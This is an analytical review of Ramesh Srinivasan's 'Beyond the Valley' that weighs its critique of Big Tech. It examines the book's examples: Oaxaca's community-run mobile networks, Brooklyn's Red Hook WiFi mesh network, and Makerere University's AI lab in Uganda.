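# Ramesh Srinivasan's "Beyond the Valley": its case against Silicon Valley and its alternatives

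## The book's argument against Silicon Valley and how it was received

*Beyond the Valley* is a 2019 book by Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It covers the power a few technology companies hold over the internet, and people in Mexico, East Africa, the United States and Europe who build or run technology on other terms. The title refers to Silicon Valley in northern California, but Srinivasan uses the name more loosely. He told Sophie Roell in *The best books on Silicon Valley* in January 2020 that it also includes Seattle, Shanghai and Beijing, as places "where the few build technologies that define the lives of the many".

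Srinivasan is a former engineer and developer of artificial intelligence, according to Li (2019), in *Professor discusses his new book which explores modern internet use*. He studied industrial engineering at Stanford, then took a master's degree at the MIT Media Lab and a doctorate in design at Harvard, according to Harmon, in *Digital media a threat to democracy, says UCLA professor of information studies*. His later work is closer to ethnography, the study of a community by spending time in it, and has taken him to Native American reservations, Bolivia and the Mexican state of Oaxaca. When the book came out, he was a national surrogate for Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, speaking for the candidate in public, and he helped the campaign with policy on small businesses and cooperatives. *Democratize the Internet* (2019), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, called the book's title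 "anodyne" and its politics "fierce".

*Beyond the Valley* has 25 chapters. Nathan Schneider (2019), who reviewed it for Times Higher Education, counted the first 16 as a critique of Silicon Valley centred on the United States, and fewer than 100 of the book's more than 300 pages as covering examples from abroad. Those examples include phone networks that Indigenous communities run in Oaxaca and technology made in Uganda and Kenya. Srinivasan told Roell that he drew on his own fieldwork, conversations with public figures such as Elizabeth Warren and Noam Chomsky, and investigative journalism by outlets such as the Guardian and ProPublica.

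### A public network in private hands

In the introduction to *Beyond the Valley*, Srinivasan writes that taxpayers funded much of the research that produced the internet, and he asks why the returns have gone to investors and executives. He described this to Roell as a general American habit of sharing the costs and privatising the profits, and compared it to medicine, where public agencies pay for drug research and companies patent the results. The history is sound, but it does not settle how much the companies owe anyone, because a great deal of private industry relies on public research, and Google and Amazon also spent heavily on things the state never built. It does weaken any claim that the companies made the internet and may set its terms alone. Srinivasan thinks they make something like that claim in softer words. He told a UCLA Arts podcast, in an interview that PBS SoCal covered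 in *Beyond Silicon Valley*, that when Mark Zuckerberg calls Facebook the world's social infrastructure, the talk of a public good is branding for a private interest.

Srinivasan next argues that the companies have enclosed an open network, replacing it with private architecture. He compares this to fences, roads and walls that steer people along routes that profit the owner. Amazon is an example, since it both runs a shop and rents computing power to other businesses. He told Roell that it would be monopolistic if Amazon used its position in cloud computing to gain an unfair advantage in retail, and he also pointed to its control of warehouses and delivery. He was asking for an investigation and did not offer proof that Amazon had done this.

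Roell objected that people want to be on the same platform because everybody else is on it. Srinivasan agreed, and answered that such a platform should not use one line of business to get ahead in another. That deals with conflicts of interest, but a user who dislikes a fairly run Facebook still has nowhere else to find the same friends. Later in the interview he added that governments should subsidise non-profit rivals, which at least addresses this problem.

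Srinivasan apparently exempts one large website, Reddit, from this criticism. According to getAbstract's summary, *Beyond the Valley* presents Reddit, a collection of discussion boards, as a surviving part of the older internet. In that account, users decide what the site recommends, Reddit does not collect their personal data, and advertisers can choose a board to appear on but cannot target individuals. The summary may leave out qualifications Srinivasan made. He also talked to Reddit's founders, according to the publisher's description of the book, so the favourable picture may owe something to them.

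The praise for Reddit has not aged well. Reddit listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in March 2024, and in the same year it sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts for training AI models. It didn't need covert tracking to do this because the posts were already public. Reddit shows that a site can look like the old internet and still sell what its users make, which supports Srinivasan's complaint about ownership better than the praise did.

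### Data, attention and wealth

Srinivasan admits that he has accepted the terms of service of Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google and Microsoft, the five companies usually called Big Tech, without understanding what he gave up. He gave up mostly data, which some of these companies depend on for income. In the surveillance business model, a company offers a free or cheap service and records what people do there. It uses the records to predict what will hold each person's attention and shows them more of it, because longer visits mean more advertisements and more behaviour to record. Advertisers pay to reach the people most likely to respond. In *How has the internet splintered our democracy?*, a talk for Big Think, Srinivasan describes ranking systems with "one output and one output only", keeping people online.

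Srinivasan links data to inequality because users and workers get no share of what it earns. He likes to compare Instagram with Kodak in 2012. Instagram had 12 employees when it sold for $1 billion, within three months of the bankruptcy of Kodak, which by his figure had 35,000. Instagram had almost no revenue, and Facebook was paying for its users and what their attention might earn later, so the price does show how a small group of owners can make a fortune from other people's activity. The Kodak side of the comparison is weaker, because digital cameras had been destroying its film business for years before Instagram existed, and Kodak's jobs did not move to Instagram.

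Srinivasan also said in the Big Think talk that about three people in the United States hold as much wealth as 195 million others, and that seven or eight people hold as much as roughly four billion worldwide. Such comparisons look extreme partly because so many people own next to nothing once you subtract their debts, and it is hard to tell how much technology contributes to them. Srinivasan partly concedes this, saying that the internet amplifies the gap but did not create it. He does not estimate how much it amplifies the gap.

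Srinivasan also challenges efficiency, the virtue these companies are proudest of. He argues that a service can save users a few minutes each while depriving them of privacy, job security or a reliable supply of news. In the introduction he stretches the argument to climate change and to two fatal air crashes in 2018 and 2019, which he blames on reliance on "AI-powered" safety features. The crashes are a bad example, because the flight-control software in those Boeing jets followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

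His argument about news is stronger. He told Roell that two people of similar background can open the same site and see completely different worlds, whereas a democracy needs some shared facts. The best-known case in the book is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used a personality test to get data on millions of Facebook users, built profiles from it and used them to target political advertising, including for Donald Trump. Srinivasan also blames Facebook. He told Roell that Zuckerberg had offered him Facebook data when the two met about ten years earlier, and he concludes that Facebook took this sort of sharing for granted. Only his word supports the anecdote, but if he is right, the scandal was ordinary business that happened to become public. The case does not show that the profiles changed anyone's vote.

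Srinivasan also criticises companies outside big tech, such as Faception, which uses machine learning to try to predict IQ, personality and violent behaviour from facial features and bone structure. He compares this to the old practice of treating black people's faces and bodies as evidence of inferiority, and warns against assuming that a system is neutral because a computer runs it.

Amazon's face-recognition software, Rekognition, ought to be the stronger case, because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested it by comparing photographs of members of Congress with a database of police mugshots. But the book misreports the results, at least in the passage that one reader quotes on its Goodreads page. The passage gives an error rate of 5 per cent for Congress as a whole and 39 per cent for nonwhite members. These rates cannot both be true, because 5 per cent of 535 members is about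 27 people, while 39 per cent of the nonwhite members, who made up roughly a fifth of Congress, or a little over 100 people, would be about 40. The ACLU's 39 per cent was the share of the false matches that involved members of colour. Their error rate was around 10 per cent, against 4 per cent for white members, which is still a serious bias, although the rate for members of colour is only about a quarter of the one printed in the book.

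### Blame and concessions

Although the book's politics are fierce, Srinivasan is gentle about the motives of people in the industry. He often shares panels with Facebook vice presidents and says they are "not sociopaths". He told Roell that engineers are trained to make systems fast and efficient, but not to understand politics or culture. His example is Myanmar, where he says Facebook treated the military as a legitimate source and its Rohingya victims as terrorists. He says the company could have worked with people who knew the country, such as human rights organisations in Southeast Asia.

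Yet Srinivasan told UCLA, in an interview about the book, that these companies are accountable only to their shareholders. If the problem is ignorance, Facebook can fix much of it by involving the right people in its decisions. But better-informed executives will keep making much the same choices if the problem is their duty to shareholders, until a regulator or a new owner stops them. Srinivasan wants both remedies ("all hands on deck") and does not say which cause does more damage.

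Srinivasan acknowledges that the technology companies' services are useful and that most people would not want to live without them. He uses Facebook, Twitter and Amazon himself, and he does not think individual users should be responsible for reform.

Srinivasan also admits that the book does not discuss Chinese technology companies in detail, because he could not get enough first-hand interviews. His reason is honest, but the gap is large, since by his own figures Chinese companies took 9 of the top 20 places among the world's internet leaders in 2018. They also developed under a state that controls them far more tightly than the US government controls Google. A proper comparison would have helped to separate the harms caused by American capitalism from those caused by the companies' size.

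### What reviewers made of it

Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, was sympathetic to the book but disappointed by it. He called its agenda necessary and its global range "sorely needed", but he thought the American chapters would hold few surprises for readers of the New York Times opinion pages, and he found "theoretical acuity, narrative depth and sophisticated proposals" lacking. He disclosed that Srinivasan had interviewed him about member-owned start-ups. That would probably make him kinder to the book, so his criticism carries some weight. However, he had published his own book on cooperatives the year before, and specialists nearly always want more on their own subject.

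Douglas Rushkoff, the media theorist who wrote the foreword, did not share these reservations. In his Medium article *Beyond the Valley*, Rushkoff (2019) praised Srinivasan's rigour and his decision to observe technology's effects firsthand. He also made the book sound angrier than Srinivasan did. In his account, technology companies are "killing people, enslaving children" and wrecking economies "with full knowledge". Two months later, Srinivasan told Roell that he hoped the companies were mostly just ignorant. In the same interview, he called Rushkoff a friend and recommended his book *Team Human*.

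The endorsements on the publisher's page for *Beyond the Valley* come from a similar circle. Vicente Fox, the former president of Mexico, whom Srinivasan interviewed for the book, calls it "brilliant". Cathy O'Neil, a critic of biased algorithms, urges people to read it, and her *Weapons of Math Destruction* is another of the books Srinivasan recommended to Roell. Publishers routinely collect such lines from well-disposed people, so there is nothing improper about these endorsements, but a buyer can learn very little from them.

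The book's best-known distinction is its place in Forbes' *Top Ten Technology Books Of 2019* (2020), which is the selection of one contributor, Peter High. High, who runs a business and technology consultancy, chose ten books he had found "particularly insightful", including one by the president of Microsoft and one by the founder of Taser. He had interviewed Srinivasan, and his short entry relies on the publisher's description, including its closing sentence. UCLA's magazine Ampersand announced that the book had made "Forbes' Top 10 Tech Books of 2019", which makes the list sound like a panel's choice.

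Scholarly journals, several of which had reviewed Srinivasan's *Whose Global Village?* (2017), seem to have paid this book less attention. Its 61 ratings on Goodreads average about 3.5 out of 5. One reviewer there independently makes Schneider's complaint that two-thirds of the book repeats what other books and documentaries have covered, mostly from other people's research, and that the original material begins only with Srinivasan's own fieldwork. Others welcomed a broad introduction.

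Srinivasan was writing for those other readers. He told UCLA that the book was for a general public, and Li reports that he meant the style to be journalistic rather than academic. Someone who has never thought about where Facebook's money comes from needs the familiar chapters, so it is a little unfair to criticize them for not surprising a professor of media studies. The complaint about proportion is harder to dismiss, because Srinivasan set the standard himself. He told Roell that many books on Silicon Valley start and end with critique, and that his was supposed to go further and offer a comprehensive set of actions. Yet most of the book is critique that other books had already made, although the division at chapter 16 is not perfectly clean, since the chapter on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, comes before it.

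A designer on Goodreads made the objection more usefully than Schneider did. She found the call to action abstract and wanted to read about cases where designers had involved users in their work, including cases where this hadn't helped.

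## Networks owned by their users in Oaxaca and Brooklyn

Srinivasan's article *In Oaxaca, an Unlikely Union Between Hackers and Indigenous Peoples*, adapted from the book, describes villages in the mountains of southern Mexico that run their own mobile phone networks. They run them through Telecomunicaciones Indígenas Comunitarias (TIC), a non-profit association that grew out of work by hackers, activists and Indigenous leaders. Rhizomatica, an organisation that helps communities build their own communications, helped to found TIC. Srinivasan calls TIC the largest community-owned mobile phone network in the world.

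### Why the carriers stayed away

Santa María Yaviche, a Zapotec village in northern Oaxaca, began asking for home phone lines in 2008. *Apropiación tecnológica comunitaria de las redes de telecomunicación* (Peña Rico, 2024), a doctoral thesis based on fieldwork there, reports that the phone company Telmex ignored some requests and answered others by saying that one public telephone was enough for so small a place. The village then asked for a mobile antenna. Telcel, Mexico's largest mobile carrier, wanted at least 5,000 users and an investment of six million pesos, and its rival Movistar gave much the same answer. Talea de Castro, a nearby village of 2,400 people, also failed to get service from Telcel's parent company. The anthropologist Roberto González, who first went to Talea in 1994, tells the village's story in the SAPIENS article *Why a Mexican Village's DIY Cellphone Network Matters*.

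Srinivasan sums up the carriers' reasoning as "Too few bodies, not enough money". By their own arithmetic they were right, since TIC's whole network, at about 4,000 people, was still smaller than Telcel's minimum for one antenna. But a network could be built much more cheaply. Talea's assembly voted to spend 400,000 pesos (about US$30,000) on its network in 2013, and a few months later Rhizomatica asked Yaviche for 50,000 pesos, a tower and a well-ventilated room. A friend of González's in Talea complained that Telcel's owners, the Slim family, were rich enough to subsidise a rural service. They were, which is an argument for making carriers serve remote places but does not show that villages should own the equipment.

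Telecoms planners call remote places the "last mile", the final stretch of a network designed elsewhere. Srinivasan, arguing for user ownership, would treat them as the "first mile" and begin with what the villagers want, how much they will pay and who should own the network.

### How a village network works

A village joins by a vote of its assembly, and Rhizomatica would not install anything in Yaviche without the minutes of the vote. Yaviche's assembly agreed in 2013, but the village was already putting its spare money and labour into a secondary school, so it asked the people who ran the community radio station to run the phone network too.

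The village owns a small base station that uses GSM, a second-generation (2G) mobile standard for calls and text messages. Open-source software, which anyone may use and change, connects calls between phones in the village. Calls to anywhere else travel as data through an internet provider, much as Skype calls do. Local calls work without an internet connection. When Yaviche's network opened on 26 September 2013, it detected 300 phones, which people had been using as cameras, torches and music players. Villagers could call one another from that day, although broadband did not arrive until February 2014.

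The villages do not own the connections that carry calls beyond them. According to TIC's entry in a project database of the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, a community runs the local network, a local company runs the link out of the village and a global company runs the backbone. Srinivasan acknowledges that even long-distance calls within Mexico often pass through servers in the United States. In Talea, storms and internet outages sometimes interrupted the service. Users control the price and rules of their village network, but they still rely on companies to reach people outside the village.

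Srinivasan traces this way of running things to *comunalidad*, a term that the Oaxacan thinkers Jaime Martínez Luna and Floriberto Díaz Gómez coined for a way of life that puts the community before the individual. Villagers practise it in their assemblies, where they discuss and vote on shared concerns. Srinivasan contrasts this with a phone company, which signs up its customers one at a time.

When the assembly in Yaviche discussed the network, younger villagers asked for internet access too. The assembly refused and allowed only calls and texts, because many people thought that much of what is online would not benefit the village. A company would have sold data to anyone who wanted it. Yaviche moved to 4G in 2022, after people had decided that the new technology was not damaging village life. The network's automatic messages are in Xhidza, the local Zapotec language.

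Still, the young people of Yaviche waited about nine years. Srinivasan grants that so much togetherness may sound claustrophobic to outsiders, but he says that in the Indigenous view it is rewarding rather than limiting. The young people might have disagreed. Peña Rico also reports that each household sends one representative to the assembly, usually a man, although families try to discuss the matter at dinner first.

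### How big TIC is

Srinivasan writes that TIC has networks in "at least 63" communities, and later that it has fourteen participating towns. The ITU entry gives both figures, listing 14 operating communities whose networks cover 63 localities. So 14 places ran equipment, and the signal reached the smaller settlements around them. Peña Rico counts 20 communities in July 2017, while APC, an international association that works with Rhizomatica, counted 14 in September 2018 and 18 in 2021. The counts may use different definitions, but they don't show steady growth.

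The network served more than 3,500 people, or about 250 for each operating town, at 42 pesos (about US$2) a month. If all 3,500 paid, they brought in 147,000 pesos (about $7,000) a month. The villages kept most of this to pay for electricity, internet access and labour. Their share was 60 per cent according to Mexico News Daily's *16 mountain communities in Oaxaca band together to get phone service*, which would leave TIC with 58,800 pesos. Divided among its eight paid staff, that is 7,350 pesos (about $350) each a month, with nothing left for travel, equipment or lawyers. TIC's share was even smaller in Yaviche, at 10 pesos of the 32-peso fee in 2017. Besides subscriptions, TIC must have relied on grants or its partner organisations.

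Even 147,000 pesos may be too high. Yaviche had about 500 registered users in November 2017, but only around 50 were using the network. Srinivasan does not say whether his 3,500 users are registered or active. If they are registered, and other villages were like Yaviche, the number of active users was far lower.

The claim that TIC is the world's largest community-owned mobile network is plausible, mainly because there are so few. Guifi.net, a community network in Catalonia, has tens of thousands of connection points, but it provides internet access over Wi-Fi and fibre, not mobile service. The claim also depends on what counts as community-owned. Some customer-owned rural telephone cooperatives in the United States have run mobile services and may well have had more users than TIC. APC's description of TIC as Mexico's fourth largest mobile operator is more misleading. It makes sense only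 if the ranking is limited to operators with their own network, and the fourth of these was tiny.

### The fight for spectrum

A mobile network needs radio frequencies, and the Mexican state decides who may use them. The first village networks used frequencies that no company had taken. González writes that their builders persuaded the regulators before the launch in Talea in March 2013, but Peña Rico says they started without a permit and told the ministry some months later. The government gave them a two-year experimental licence in 2014. In July 2016 the regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), granted TIC a 30-year licence to offer services and a separate licence for spectrum. These covered Oaxaca and four other states.

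TIC then received a bill of nearly a million pesos for using the spectrum in 2016 and 2017. Subscriptions would take almost seven months to cover it, even if all 3,500 users paid. The IFT refused TIC's request for an exemption, and TIC went to court in December 2017.

According to the Mexican Supreme Court's summary of the case, *Reseña del Amparo en Revisión 603/2019* (SCJN, 2023), TIC pointed out that the law exempted some charities and public bodies from the charge, but not Indigenous licence holders. It also argued that the charge was an economic barrier to a constitutional right, since Mexico's constitution requires the state to create conditions in which Indigenous peoples can acquire and run their own media. A lower judge ruled for TIC, and the IFT, the president and the lower house of Congress all appealed.

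The Supreme Court first asked whether lawmakers had made a separate rule to help a group that the constitution requires them to help, and, if they had, whether the rule reasonably worked. The law failed the first part of this test because it charged a non-profit Indigenous network on the same terms as a commercial carrier. On 13 January 2021 all five judges voted to exempt TIC from the charge.

The judges said that Congress could still charge Indigenous licence holders if a new rule passed the same test, so the ruling is narrower than the exemption APC celebrated. One of the five judges, Jorge Mario Pardo Rebolledo, doubted that the constitution requires free or cheap spectrum. He agreed with the result because the law discriminated against TIC by exempting similar bodies.

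In July 2025, after a hurried and disputed debate, Mexico replaced its telecoms law with the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley en Materia de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión* (2025). That April, Indigenous media collectives from Oaxaca, Michoacán and Puebla had protested in *Excluyen a radios indígenas y comunitarias del foro* (2025) that a congressional forum on the subject had left them out. The new law does not by itself undo TIC's victory, because the disputed charge came from a separate law on federal fees. But Congress can still write a new version of that charge to replace the 2016 one, which the court struck down.

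Villages that start without a licence take a bigger risk. In March 2026 the Supreme Court upheld fines and equipment seizures for unlicensed telecoms services, as El Cronista reported. The case concerned the old law, but the court would presumably accept similar penalties under the new one. If Peña Rico is right about how the first networks began, a village that copied them today could lose its base station.

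### When the carriers came

Srinivasan writes that if a carrier like Movistar or Telcel ever offered service to these communities, it would probably charge several times what it charges in cities. But Movistar had already launched a rural service in 2014, five years before the book came out, and Talea was one of the first places it reached. Srinivasan names Talea as the first town to join TIC, but dates this to 2012, a year too early, and does not mention in the article that the town had left TIC.

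Talea's network attracted more than 700 subscribers within weeks. But it depended on the municipality for its premises, electricity and internet connection, and municipal officials there serve for only a year. The officials who took over in 2014 preferred Movistar, which arrived with advertising, special offers and gifts. The community network's administrator later told Peña Rico that about 90 per cent of the population used the commercial service. González adds that villagers accused its two local founders of corruption and mismanagement, and that state legislators worked to destroy the community network. Many people also wanted smartphones and 3G, which the village network could not offer.

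Six other villages, in the Cajonos area, left for less dramatic reasons. They shared a network that San Pedro Cajonos managed. A technical fault there cut off the whole group, the authorities quarrelled with TIC, and some months later Telcel offered its own service. Peña Rico does not date these events, but the loss of six villages would be enough to explain the fall from 20 communities in 2017 to 14 in 2018.

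Peña Rico thinks the village networks encouraged the carriers to come, and the timing in Talea fits. If so, the networks helped even the villagers who abandoned them, because those villagers got a service the carriers had refused them for years. That is a success if the aim was to connect people, but Srinivasan's argument is about who owns the technology, and by that measure Talea is a failure.

TIC has responded by becoming a virtual operator, a company that sells mobile service over someone else's network. It uses the 4G network of Altán, a wholesaler majority-owned by the Mexican state. Indigenous cooperatives in the state of Puebla had opened Wiki Katat, the first community operator of this kind, in 2022. Their own 2G antenna, put up in 2020, had not survived the arrival of Telcel's 4G, according to El Cronista. Customers of a virtual operator get mobile internet and a SIM card that works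 across the country. At Wiki Katat, part of each top-up goes to the local seller and part to community projects.

The villages give up the towers in exchange. Adriana Labardini, a lawyer who works with APC and Rhizomatica and supports the model, writes that Altán nearly went bankrupt before the government rescued it. She also says that its satellite links gave remote areas much worse service than cities got, until it installed a better connection in Cuetzalán, where Wiki Katat is based. A cooperative can decide how to spend its earnings, but it cannot repair Altán's network or choose where the next antenna goes. It also competes with many other virtual operators, of which IFT counted at least 124 in 2023.

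TIC is still working on its own infrastructure. In October 2025, staff of TIC and its partner REDES wrote for APC that some communities still ran their original 2G networks, and that TIC was working on fibre-optic internet with a community radio station in Capulálpam, Oaxaca. They gave no number of villages or subscribers, so it is hard to tell whether TIC is growing. Starlink's satellite internet, sold in Mexico since 2021, needs no tower nearby and could take customers away. But a village can also connect to the internet through a satellite dish and share the connection over its own network.

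### Red Hook

*Keeping Network Power Local* (2019), which Aditi Mehta wrote with Srinivasan, is the book's chapter on a network in the United States, Red Hook WiFi. This free service operates in a low-lying part of Brooklyn, New York, where more than half the residents live in a single public housing development, the Red Hook Houses. It is a mesh network, in which routers pass traffic to one another, so if one fails, another can often take over.

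Red Hook Initiative, a local community centre, set up the first router in December 2011. Tony Schloss, who ran its technology programmes, wanted a way to share radio stories that young residents had made. He built the network with Alyx Baldwin, a design student, and the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America. Brooklyn Fiber, a small internet provider, supplied the connection. The centre paid and trained young people from the Houses as "digital stewards" to install and repair the equipment.

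Hurricane Sandy flooded Red Hook in October 2012 and knocked out power and phone lines, but the network, which had two routers, stayed up. The Verge reported in 2023 that a thousand people a day used it in the aftermath. The builders' account, New America's *Red Hook Initiative WiFi & Tidepools* (2013), puts the figure at up to 300, and is probably more reliable because they wrote it within months of the storm.

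The storm also led a city programme with federal funding to give the community centre about $1 million in 2015, and the network grew to some 20 locations. Its systems administrator remembered 500 users a week. Green, in *How Free Wifi Became the Unlikely Lifeline for One Brooklyn Neighborhood*, gives a lower figure for 2018 of about 160 log-ins a week, or just over 8,500 in the year.

The administrator left in 2016 and Schloss in 2017. When the grant ran out in 2019, the centre handed the community network to Sky Packets, a company that had helped to install it. By 2023 only about ten locations still worked. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Red Hook WiFi* (2023) listed the network as active in September 2024, but such entries can easily go out of date.

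The network never extended inside the Red Hook Houses, where it would have mattered most. The housing authority was willing, but only if the community centre found the money. Later the city began offering public housing residents free or cheap internet from large providers, but it gave Red Hook low priority, partly because the area already had free outdoor Wi-Fi.

### Money and maintenance

Connectivity and electricity for Red Hook WiFi cost roughly $3,000 a month. The $1 million grant would have covered that for nearly 28 years, but not wages for repairs. The city had given the money for expansion and a youth programme, and a bigger network needed more maintenance just as the funding ended. A smaller grant spread over more years might have done more good.

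Other neighbourhoods had similar trouble. New America received $4 million from the same programme to build six more networks with local charities. One charity, on Staten Island, gave up when it realised how much work the network would take, and another, in Gowanus, passed its network to an internet provider. Greta Byrum directed New America's programme and had every reason to defend mesh networks, but she told The Verge that she would not recommend them for serving "lots and lots of people", because they create too many problems of ownership and maintenance.

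In a guide, the Open Technology Institute calls people the most important part of any community technology project and recommends training residents to make repairs. TIC trains village technicians for the same reason. But trained people can still leave. Red Hook's former administrator now works in IT support at Google, and some of the stewards went to Sky Packets. Those jobs are a good result for a youth programme, but the departures left the community centre with few people to fix the routers.

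Yaviche has been luckier or better organised than Talea. The group that runs its radio station has also looked after the phones since 2013, so the network did not depend on each year's officials the way Talea's did. But the radio presenters have no salary, and many also farm. An international organisation funded small allowances for four years, and Peña Rico warns that this support is not permanent.

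## Technology made in Uganda and Kenya

Foreign grants also pay for much of the work at the artificial intelligence lab at Makerere University in Kampala, Uganda, which Srinivasan visited for the book. Researchers who had done part of their doctorates abroad started it around 2009. According to Wamai, writing for the university's endowment fund, the lab picks a pressing local problem, looks for a suitable computing method, and works with the people who should benefit. One project attached a phone to a microscope to detect malaria parasites, which cut diagnosis from 30 minutes to five. Another, Kudu, matched farmers with buyers by text message. In 2013 it recorded offers and requests worth more than $1 million, though Wamai does not say how many led to a sale.

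### Praise and payment

In *Uganda's Homegrown AI* (2021), an extract from the book, Srinivasan befriends Daniel Mutembesa, an engineer at the lab. Mutembesa built a machine-learning model of how farmers decide whether to use treatments that agricultural scientists recommend. It draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. For example, a farmer who uproots diseased plants gains less if neighbours leave theirs in the ground, because whiteflies carry disease between gardens.

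Mutembesa liked game theory because it needs few assumptions, which makes it less likely to bring foreign ideas about farming into Uganda. But a game theory model still has to assume something about what people want, and money was apparently the wrong guess. Srinivasan reports that the national agricultural institute influenced farmers far more than the lab would have by paying them, and he concludes that "praise matters more than money".

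He gives no figures for this. The closest published evidence is a pilot that Mutembesa, Omongo and Mwebaze (2019) describe in *Crowdsourcing real-time viral disease and pest information*. They gave phones to 29 farmers, crop experts and agricultural advisers, and asked them for weekly photographs of diseased cassava, a staple root crop in Uganda. Over 76 weeks they tried free mobile data, reminders, phone calls, public praise for the best contributors, and a payment of 250 Ugandan shillings (about 5 cents) per report, later doubled. Farmers sent more reports after calls and praise, while payment mostly increased reports from the crop experts.

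However, the lab often changed several incentives at once. A week after it doubled the payment, it stopped sending free data, so farmers had to pay for their uploads before they earned anything. That alone might explain why the higher rate did not tempt them. Mutembesa and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was not a controlled experiment. It also tested whether farmers would send photographs, which is a much smaller request than asking them to follow a scientist's advice about a crop their family eats.

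Money seems to have mattered more in the lab's next trial, which Mutembesa, Mwebaze and colleagues (2019) report in *Mobile community sensing with smallholder farmers in a developing nation*. The lab paid 175 farmers every week, at a rate that rose with the number of images they sent. They sent more than 87,000 images in 227 days. That is about 15 per person each week, compared with three in the first pilot. A few people sent more than 2,500 in a single week, and the lab had to cap the payments. Submissions fell as the budget ran out. Better phones, weekly calls from a call centre and status probably helped too. The top contributor, a woman who sent nearly 9,000 images, led the farmers' group in her district.

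### Diagnosing cassava from a photograph

The lab used such photographs to teach software to recognise disease. Government experts labelled each leaf as healthy or as having mosaic disease, brown streak disease, bacterial blight or green mite damage. The lab trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from examples, until its answers matched the labels. A small version runs on a phone, so a farmer can point the camera at a leaf, tap the screen and get a diagnosis within seconds. Pictures also suit a country with more than 40 languages, because the farmer does not have to describe the symptoms to an expert.

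In 2019 the lab and Google ran a public competition with 9,436 labelled images from about 200 Ugandan farmers. Mwebaze, Gebru and colleagues (2019) report in *iCassava 2019 Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Challenge* that the top three of the 87 entrants were right about 93 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "mosaic disease" would have scored 47 per cent.

The competition task was easier than diagnosing plants in a real garden. The organisers cropped some images to centre the leaf, and they corrected or removed images that experts had labelled inconsistently. Only 6 per cent of the test images showed healthy leaves, so the score is a poor guide to how often the software would raise a false alarm among mostly healthy plants. Entrants also did not have to make their programs small enough for a phone. *A field-based recommender system for crop disease detection using machine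 learning* (Omara, Talavera and colleagues, 2023) describes a phone app, built on the same images, that was 88 per cent accurate.

Even that would improve on farmers' own diagnoses, though the comparison is rough because the images were different. In the 175-farmer trial, experts checked 7,491 of the farmers' diagnoses and agreed with about 60 per cent of them, but with only 28 per cent of those that named brown streak disease. Such mistakes could lead a family to destroy plants unnecessarily.

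Farmers found faults in the app that had not come up in the competition. Ernest Mwebaze, who used to co-lead the lab, recalled in AIhub's *Interview with Ernest Mwebaze* (2023) that one man pointed the app at his wife and it diagnosed cassava mosaic disease. The app could only choose between the four problems and a healthy plant, so the team rebuilt it to detect when an image did not show cassava. The team also found that a handheld device that shines light through a leaf could detect disease about six weeks earlier than a photograph could. That work used only about 20 diseased and 20 healthy plants, and few small farmers could afford the device.

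None of these studies measured whether farmers with the app harvested more cassava. Mutembesa said in *AI in Africa*, on the podcast Practical AI, that the lab had followed about 200 farmers for three years and found that those who used its tools tended to do better. He said about half or more had become people their neighbours went to for information. But he mentioned no comparison group, and the lab had picked farmers who could read, owned a phone and belonged to a farmers' association. Such farmers might well have prospered without the lab's tools.

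### Local problems, foreign money

The Gates Foundation paid for the first cassava pilot and the US government for the second. "We are forced to follow the funding and the rules of the funder", Mutembesa told Srinivasan, referring to Uganda in general. Srinivasan worries that the lab may therefore not always study the questions that matter most to the country. He gives no example of a question it had to drop, and it is hard to object to its choice to work on cassava disease.

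The damage is easier to see in how long projects last. The second pilot's American grant ran for only 12 months, according to the National Academies' *Scaled deployment of smart-phone agro-applications for field based diagnosis*, though crop disease is a continuing problem. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who heads the lab, told Practical AI that she did not want its tools to end with their funding. The aid agency USAID, one of the pilot's two American funders, closed in 2025.

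Srinivasan discusses this alongside the work of Dambisa Moyo, a Zambian economist whose book *Dead Aid* (2009) calls aid "an unmitigated political, economic, and humanitarian disaster" for most of the developing world. In his summary, aid puts young Africans in a subservient position and places foreign goals above local creativity. He also repeats a muddled complaint about farm subsidies "guaranteed" by the World Trade Organization. The organization limits subsidies, and rich governments pay them to their own farmers.

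Srinivasan only partly agrees with Moyo. He says that some aid, including support from Google, helped build a strong lab at Makerere and brought researchers across Africa together. But he says aid does little good if it ignores Ugandans' culture and wishes. He says Rwanda accepted money from the International Monetary Fund on its own terms, and he prefers that approach.

He could have disagreed with Moyo more. Her book is mainly about aid to governments, which she thinks encourages corruption and frees rulers from answering to taxpayers. A grant for photographing cassava leaves does neither. Her broader evidence is also hard to interpret, because donors send more aid to countries that are already in trouble. Rwanda's example is not much use to a university lab either, since a government can bargain with lenders in a way that a few researchers competing for grants cannot.

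The lab still depends on foreign funders. The Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) records a grant of $249,400 over 18 months for work on speech recognition in African languages. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British government are backing a new AI research centre at Makerere. Makerere researchers also worked with Google on a collection of African speech, which Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) present in *WAXAL*. The collection has about 1,250 hours of transcribed recordings in 24 languages, according to *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026).

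Some of this research has clear local uses. Nakatumba-Nabende (2024) writes that the lab's app for asking experts questions was so popular with farmers that the experts could not keep up. The lab then built a system that matches new questions to old ones and returns an expert's earlier answer. Because many farmers were more comfortable in their own languages than in English, it also added speech recognition, so farmers can now ask questions aloud in Luganda, Uganda's most widely used local language.

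### A Ugandan model built on a Chinese one

Mwebaze now runs Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit that works with the Makerere lab. In October 2025 Sunbird released two language models, Sunflower 14B and 32B, which Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sunflower*. They have 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Sunbird made them by further training Qwen 3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download and modify, on Ugandan material. Because so little writing in Ugandan languages is online, Sunbird scanned out-of-print books and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local station, Simba FM.

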